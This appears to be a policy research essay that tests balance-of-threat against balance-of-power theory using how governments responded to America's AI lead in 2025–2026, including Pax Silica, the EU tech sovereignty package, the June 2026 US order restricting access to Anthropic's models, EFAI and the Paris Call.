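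| Keeps using the leader's systems while paying for a substitute | Hedging |
| Gives the leader exclusive access or control, after its own assessments called the leader hostile | Bandwagoning |
| Does the same after its assessments called the leader friendly | Alignment without threat |
| Subsidises AI companies without restricting foreign suppliers | No response |

National programmes for "sovereign AI", which aim to put a country in control of its own AI, show why such rules matter. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge observes that these strategies generally treat any dependence on others as a weakness to remove, although complete self-reliance is impossible. Nearly every programme will therefore replace some foreign parts and keep others, so coders could disagree about whether it is balancing or hedging. Under the rules above, it is hedging until the government restricts the leader's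 systems.

Chatham House (2026) also predicts that geopolitical tension and worries about dependence will push more countries to develop their own AI, and that a divided world with several AI powers may follow. If that happens, followers of both Walt and Waltz could claim to have expected it. That would be harder if the forecast named the governments most likely to break away and explained why.

The deadline could be 31 December 2028, three weeks before the next American president takes office, so that a change of administration doesn't alter perceived intent partway through. The exact date matters. Within eight months of the Huawei study's coding date, Canada had moved from partial restrictions to a full ban, and Turkey had moved the other way by signing an agreement with the company.

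Supporters of each rival theory should also write down what they expect. A follower of Waltz would give most states a high chance of balancing, because the leader's strength is the same for all of them. Someone who agrees with Wohlforth that a large enough lead makes balancing too expensive would give them all a low chance. The theory that did best in the Huawei study implies that countries with many American troops will stay with the United States even if they distrust it. Şahin (2026), in *Algorithmic Bipolarity*, expects technical standards and infrastructure to draw other states towards American or Chinese military AI, so a forecaster could predict each government's choice from the systems it already uses.

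### Scoring ten states

An invented example shows how such a forecast could do better or worse than its rivals. Ten states have to respond to the leader, and four of them see it as hostile. Balance-of-threat theory predicts a 0.8 chance of balancing for each of these four and a 0.2 chance for each of the other six. Balance-of-power theory predicts a 0.7 chance for each of the ten. A third forecast assumes the leader is too far ahead to balance against and predicts a 0.1 chance for each.

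A forecast's score is the average squared difference between the probability of balancing it gives each state and the result, which is 1 if the state balances and 0 if it does anything else. A perfect forecast scores 0, and giving every state a 0.5 chance always scores 0.25. If the four suspicious states and one of the others balance, balance-of-threat theory has a squared error of 0.04 for each of the nine states it got roughly right and 0.64 for the one it got wrong. The total is 1.00, so the average over the ten states is 0.10. The table gives the scores for this result and three others.

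| Which states balance | Balance of threat | Balance of power | Too far ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The four suspicious states and one other | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| None of the four, but five others | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| All ten | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| None | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

Balance-of-threat theory clearly wins in the first row and loses badly in the second, so a forecast written this way can fail. The last row shows why the choice of rival forecasts matters. If no state balances, balance-of-threat theory is wrong about all four suspicious states but still beats balance-of-power theory, because it predicted less balancing overall. Without the third forecast, a supporter could present this result as a success for perceived intent.

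Even in the first row, part of balance-of-threat theory's advantage comes from better predicting how many states would balance. Its forecast implied 4.4 of the ten, balance-of-power theory's implied seven, and five did. A forecast that gave every state the same 0.44 chance would also imply 4.4, but without distinguishing between states. It would score about 0.25, so most of the improvement from 0.29 to 0.10 comes from predicting which states would balance. If every group of five states were equally likely to balance, the group would include all four suspicious states in only 6 of 252 cases, or about 2% of the time, though real governments would influence one another.

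### When the lead grows faster than the evidence

AI may change too quickly for this schedule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that an early lead could help a state build better AI sooner, and so change the balance of power rapidly. If the leader's offensive capability doubled every six months, it would grow 16-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028, while a careful assessment of its intentions might appear once a year. A state that balanced in 2028 might be reacting to the new capability instead of the hostility it saw in 2026.

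Comparing states solves part of this problem, because the leader's growth is visible to all of them. If suspicious states balance and trusting states do not, growth alone can't explain the difference. The forecaster could also repeat the intent survey every six months and make a new forecast from each round, leaving the earlier forecasts unchanged.

Patell and Guest identify a harder problem, which is that a leader's present intentions may be a poor guide to what it would do with far more power. Leaders change, and so do their aims once dominance becomes possible. Suppose another government sees a 10% chance that the United States is hostile now, and a 30% chance that a friendly United States would turn hostile after gaining a decisive lead. If it also assumes that a hostile United States would stay hostile, the chance of facing a hostile leader later is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37%. Further acts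 of restraint could lower that only to 30%, even if they removed all suspicion about the present.

A poll or intelligence report about current intentions would therefore miss most of what this government fears. Forecasters should ask about both periods and decide beforehand which answer to use. The answer about the later period seems better suited to AI, but if everyone assumes that great power makes a state aggressive, perceived aggressive intent will rise and fall with capability, and Walt's forecast will be hard to tell from Waltz's.

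The same problem limits what a leader can do to reassure others. A president would lose face by breaking a public promise of restraint, but that penalty may look small next to the gains from a decisive lead. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to use its AI to threaten another state's survival. If these worked, they would reduce offensive capability as well as suspicion. A researcher who coded the result only as friendlier intent would overstate the effect of perceived intent.

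### Whose intentions count?

Most of the systems that give the United States its lead belong to private companies. According to Segal, American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. A foreign government assessing the threat has to judge what the companies want, what Washington wants, and who would prevail in a dispute between them.

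Foreign officials may not separate American AI companies from the American government. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. On that view, statements by the heads of AI companies are also evidence of American intentions. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, arguing that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A researcher who coded perceived intent from official statements alone would miss this argument, which a Chinese planner would probably notice.

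Disputes between companies and the state are harder to interpret. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, even though American forces were using its Claude model to support operations in Iran. One foreign government might conclude that American companies can restrain their military, and another that the military will punish any company that tries. The forecaster should therefore look for what each foreign government wrote about the episode rather than decide what it shows about American intentions. The forecaster should also score the expected behaviour of the companies and of the state separately.

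Companies' decisions also make a country's response harder to measure. Christie and colleagues count a country as partly rejecting Huawei if its main telecoms operators gave their contracts to other suppliers. That is sensible for a study of Huawei's market, but an operator may simply have received a better offer. A test of balance-of-threat theory should count a purchase only if the government required it or paid for it.

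### Too weak to balance

An overwhelming lead could make the theory impossible to test, because Walt expects very weak states, and states without useful allies, to bandwagon. Brookings, an American think tank, cites an estimate that private AI investment in 2025 was about $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed money. It concludes that no coalition of middle powers could come close to American spending. Segal thinks middle powers may never catch up if AI starts to improve itself. Defenders of Walt's theory could count it as a success if these states balance anyway, and say they were too weak if they don't.

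The forecaster can prevent this by publishing a list of exempt states, but the list depends on who counts as an available ally. Suppose the rule exempts any state that, together with its possible partners, has less than a fifth of the leader's computing power. On Segal's figures, all countries other than the United States and China together have at most 10% of the world's total. That is about 13% of the American amount, so they are all exempt unless China counts as a possible partner, because China alone has exactly a fifth of the American amount. The theory therefore predicts balancing by a European government only if that government would ever accept Chinese help, and the forecaster has to decide whether it would before seeing what it does.

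The exemption also removes the effect of perceived intent. If all four suspicious states in the example were exempt, balance-of-threat theory would have to lower their chance of balancing from 0.8 to perhaps 0.2, the same as for the other six. It would then make nearly the same forecast as the theory that the leader is too far ahead, so a good score would not be evidence on whether intent matters.

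Computing power is probably too narrow a test of weakness, though. A state with little AI of its own may control a part of the supply chain that the leader needs, or have nuclear weapons, which Fearon expects to keep their deterrent value. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotaging a large AI project is easier than protecting one. If so, a state could resist without matching the leader's spending. A better rule would exempt only states that have none of these ways to resist and no partner that has one.

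If that rule still exempts nearly everyone, the forecaster should say that the case can't test perceived intent. A usable test needs several states that could resist, some suspicious of the leader and some not. Three of each is close to the minimum. If exactly three of the six balanced, they would be the three suspicious ones by chance one time in 20.

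## What states did about the AI leader in 2025 and 2026

Governments responded to the American lead in AI in different ways. China worked on replacing American chips, European governments funded alternatives to American models, India joined a supply-chain alliance led by the United States, and nine governments signed a declaration on AI safety that the United States and China did not sign. In June 2026 the United States cut foreigners off from two of its most capable models for 19 days. Comparing what other governments believed and did before and after the cutoff gives a rough test of whether American conduct changed either.

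### China replaces American chips

China set up a state fund for its chipmakers in 2014, eight years before Washington began restricting sales of advanced AI chips, so those restrictions cannot have started the programme, though they may well have enlarged it. The fund's third round, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Beijing says its aim is self-reliance.

A better test came in July 2025, when Washington let the American company Nvidia resume sales of the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. China's internet regulator promptly summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. A government that only wanted more computing power would have welcomed the chips. The regulator's reaction is consistent with fear of what Washington might do with them, but also with a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers from a stronger competitor.

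In the same month Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. Offering other governments a forum that Washington does not lead looks like soft balancing, but Waltz's followers would expect it as readily as Walt's would.

### Pax Silica

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025, according to Socialist Voice's *Pax Silica* (2026). The initiative is meant to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals. An American official told the news agency IANS that it had 24 members by 26 June 2026, and that 35 countries had signed a joint statement on AI by then, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026).

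India signed the initiative's San Francisco Declaration at about the same time. Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's aims as safer supply chains, cooperation on semiconductors and countering competition from China. Walt's theory easily explains India's decision, since India borders China and has fought a war with it. India joined despite Trump's tariffs, which suggests that it either feared China more or badly wanted the technology.

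The growth of Pax Silica is some evidence against Waltz's theory if AI is the relevant kind of power, because secondary states joined the leader. His followers could reply that China is now America's equal overall. The growth is weaker evidence for Walt's theory than it looks, because joining seems to require little of members and a government might sign only for the contracts. The same official, Jacob Helberg, stressed that the arrangement was flexible and said members could help set its priorities.

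Washington also offers money. Helberg mentioned a $50 million aid package for Panama to introduce an AI logistics platform. Trump's claims on Panama had given its government some reason to fear the United States. Taking the money out of fear would be bandwagoning by a weak state, but threat would play no part if Panama just wanted a better logistics system.

### Europe's plans before the order

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission presented a package of measures on semiconductors, AI, cloud computing and open-source software. Its announcement, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), gives autonomy and resilience as the reasons. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists targets of an additional €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud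 computing, AI and "gigafactories" (very large AI computing centres). The Commission does not have most of this money but hopes to mobilise it.

The package would go beyond subsidies by favouring European firms in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI, according to Daily Sabah's *EU unveils tech sovereignty package to advance own AI, cloud capacity* (2026). If the EU adopted this rule and cited a danger from Washington, a coder could reasonably call it balancing. The rule is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the package's two draft laws, as China Daily (2026) reports.

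Blancato (2026), in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*, presents the plan as a follow-up to the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister. Europe imports more than 80% of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, mainly from the United States. Draghi published his report before Trump won his second term, so at least part of the European programme can't be a response to anything Trump did in that term.

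### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, nine days after the Commission presented its package, the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the order as apparently the first export control on specific AI models. Two days before the order, someone had claimed to have broken through Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic understood this to be the government's concern. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic could not easily check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide.

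An October 2026 Lawfare article on American licensing of AI models dates the models' return to 1 July. EU institutions waited longer, and Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported their access only on 10 September.

The G7 leaders met in France the following week. A European policy researcher told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". Emmanuel Macron, the French president, welcomed Washington's recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the order "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI takes centre stage at G7* that Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, argued that the restrictions should not discriminate against trusted partners. Bertuzzi adds that the order came just as Brussels was preparing to join Pax Silica.

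### Did governments change their minds?

These reactions do not clearly show whether anyone's opinion of the United States had changed. Regnier, the Commission's spokesman on technological sovereignty, treated the order as further proof of a case he was already making. Distrust of American technology companies had been growing in Europe before June, according to Newsday.

The clearest sign of a change comes from *Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body. On 15 June, before the French government had announced a response, the council wrote that people had often talked about a "kill switch" in recent months, but that the risk was no longer a hypothesis. That judgement concerns dependence. The council's longer note (2026) also addresses intent, arguing that the American government's vision of digital sovereignty "closely mirrors the Chinese approach", in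 which the state asserts control. However, a government can control companies without planning to harm France.

The order showed other governments that Washington could cut off access to American AI overnight and was willing to do so without exempting allies. Only the willingness is about intent, and a government could change its policy because of the capability alone.

A temporary ban on AI access can prove that Washington is able to cut off its allies without changing how they judge its intentions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a European government put the chance that Washington would use AI access to coerce allies at 20%. Suppose also that a coercive administration would order a ban 60% of the time, and one worried only about hackers 30% of the time. The order then raises the estimated chance of coercion to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.24), or about 33%. Now suppose a coercive administration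 would let access resume within three weeks 40% of the time, and a merely worried one 80% of the time. The early end of the ban halves the odds and returns the estimate to 20%, where it stood at the start of June, but the government now knows for certain that Washington can cut off access.

The order left researchers without a comparison group, because it treated allies and adversaries alike and Anthropic's worldwide shutdown affected Americans too. Researchers could instead compare countries by exposure. If dependence drove the response, governments whose companies and agencies relied most on Anthropic's models should have changed course most. If perceived intent drove it, then among governments with similar reliance, those whose officials were already unsure about Washington should have changed course most.

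### Did policy follow?

Some policy followed, aimed both at building up European AI and at regaining access to the American models. On 17 June Macron promised more French funding for AI in case international cooperation broke down. Euronews' *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (2026) reports that the two countries called for European AI sovereignty that same day at a technology fair in Paris. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes talks Macron was meanwhile leading on giving "trusted partners" access to the models.

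Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, hoped for intensive coordination with Washington. According to The National (2026), wider access would help G7 countries build cyber defences against rivals such as China. A state is hedging when it pays for a substitute for the leader's AI while asking for more access to that AI. The G7 Research Group likewise thought members meant to pursue both sovereignty and cooperation.

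The largest joint commitment came almost six months later, on 2 December, when Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission. The French presidency's press release *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a research laboratory that will pool public computing power and private investment. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion, an expected start in the second quarter of 2027, and the aim of reducing reliance on American and Chinese providers.

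Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). That is €160 million a year, roughly what American private investors put into AI every six hours in 2025, on the estimate that Brookings cites. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) reports 100 million GPU hours a year, or about 11,400 processors running day and night. The laboratory is also supposed to study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, so it may not need to match American spending to be useful. It will not replace Fable 5 or Mythos 5 soon, though, and European users have little choice but to keep buying American models in the meantime.

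The June order may have helped to create EFAI, but the timing does not prove it. Before the order, the Commission had already planned to raise far larger sums. Macron's explanation in December was about competition. He told a conference in Paris that Europeans had "no other choice" than to speed up and that he was convinced they could win the race, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Minutes or draft budgets from May and July would be much better evidence, because they would show whether officials added money after the order and why.

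### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. First reports named six signatory governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The full list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. These three may have signed after the first reports, because the declaration was open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026).

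The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, publish non-sensitive results, and issue faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers promise to have ways to shut their models down. The declaration commits no money or computing power. The signatories say they are acting because no state or company can manage the risks alone, and the risks they name include cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI.

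Concern about AI's own dangers explains the Paris Call better than soft balancing against the two superpowers does, even though neither signed it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took part in the meeting and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. Britain and Japan had been among the first to sign Pax Silica. Concern about AI's dangers would also make sense even if every government trusted Washington completely.

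National prestige may have mattered too. On 21 September, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of advanced AI, but France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, France hosted a declaration on much the same subject. Macron's term ends in 2027, and he has staked part of his legacy on AI, as Bertuzzi notes.

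### What would separate the readings

Each response has at least one plausible explanation that does not involve perceived American intent:

| Response | Balance-of-threat reading | Best rival reading | What would separate them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China replaces American chips | China fears how Washington would use its lead | China would try to match the leader whatever its aims | Whether China slows down if Washington lifts its restrictions for several years |
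| India and others join Pax Silica | They are balancing against China | They want contracts, aid and technology | Whether members accept obligations that cost them trade with China |
| The EU package and EFAI | Europeans distrust Washington | Europe wants a larger technology industry | Whether the EU treats Canadian and Japanese suppliers like European ones or like American ones |
| The Paris Call | Signatories are resisting American control of AI | They fear accidents and misuse | Whether they test European models as strictly as American ones |

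The third row matters most for perceived intent. EFAI's seven founders include Poland, which looks to the United States for protection against Russia, but not Denmark, whose military intelligence service had warned about Washington a year earlier. If fear of American intentions were the main reason for joining, Denmark should have been among the first. Its size doesn't explain its absence, since Luxembourg joined. One absence proves little, and Denmark may join later or prefer its own projects, but the membership fits industrial policy better than a response to threat.

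Reactions to American AI also overlap with reactions to American tariffs and territorial claims. The breadth of the Commission's package suggests a general worry about American technology more than a response to the AI lead. To separate them, a researcher could look for governments that changed only their AI purchases. If a government dropped American models after June 2026 but kept buying American cloud storage and aircraft, the order would be a likelier cause than the claim to Greenland.

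### Who predicted it?

Nobody seems to have used perceived intent to predict which governments would respond and how. Segal came close when he warned, after February 2026 and apparently before the order, that foreign partners could come to mistrust American technology if Washington politicised its relationship with AI companies. The first reactions to the order fit this forecast about how conduct changes trust. But Segal gave no date and named no countries, and nobody has yet shown the slower adoption of American AI that he expected.

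Walt's January forecast that the United States would keep losing partners was less accurate here, since Pax Silica grew from seven members to 24 in about six months. Walt could reply that joining a flexible arrangement doesn't show much trust, but he would then also have to discount acts of resistance that are just as easy.

The better predictions relied on other causes. EFAI fits Chatham House's forecast that dependence would lead more countries to develop their own AI, and Macron's hedging in June fits Kelly's forecast. Several of Pax Silica's first members host American troops or rely on American protection, as one would expect from the Huawei study.

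EFAI has not started work, and the EU has yet to pass the laws in its package, so it is still possible to predict Europe's response before it happens. If dependence is the main cause, the heaviest users of American AI should put in the most money relative to the size of their economies. If Walt is right, the largest contributions by that measure should come from the governments whose assessments of Washington worsened most during 2025 and 2026.
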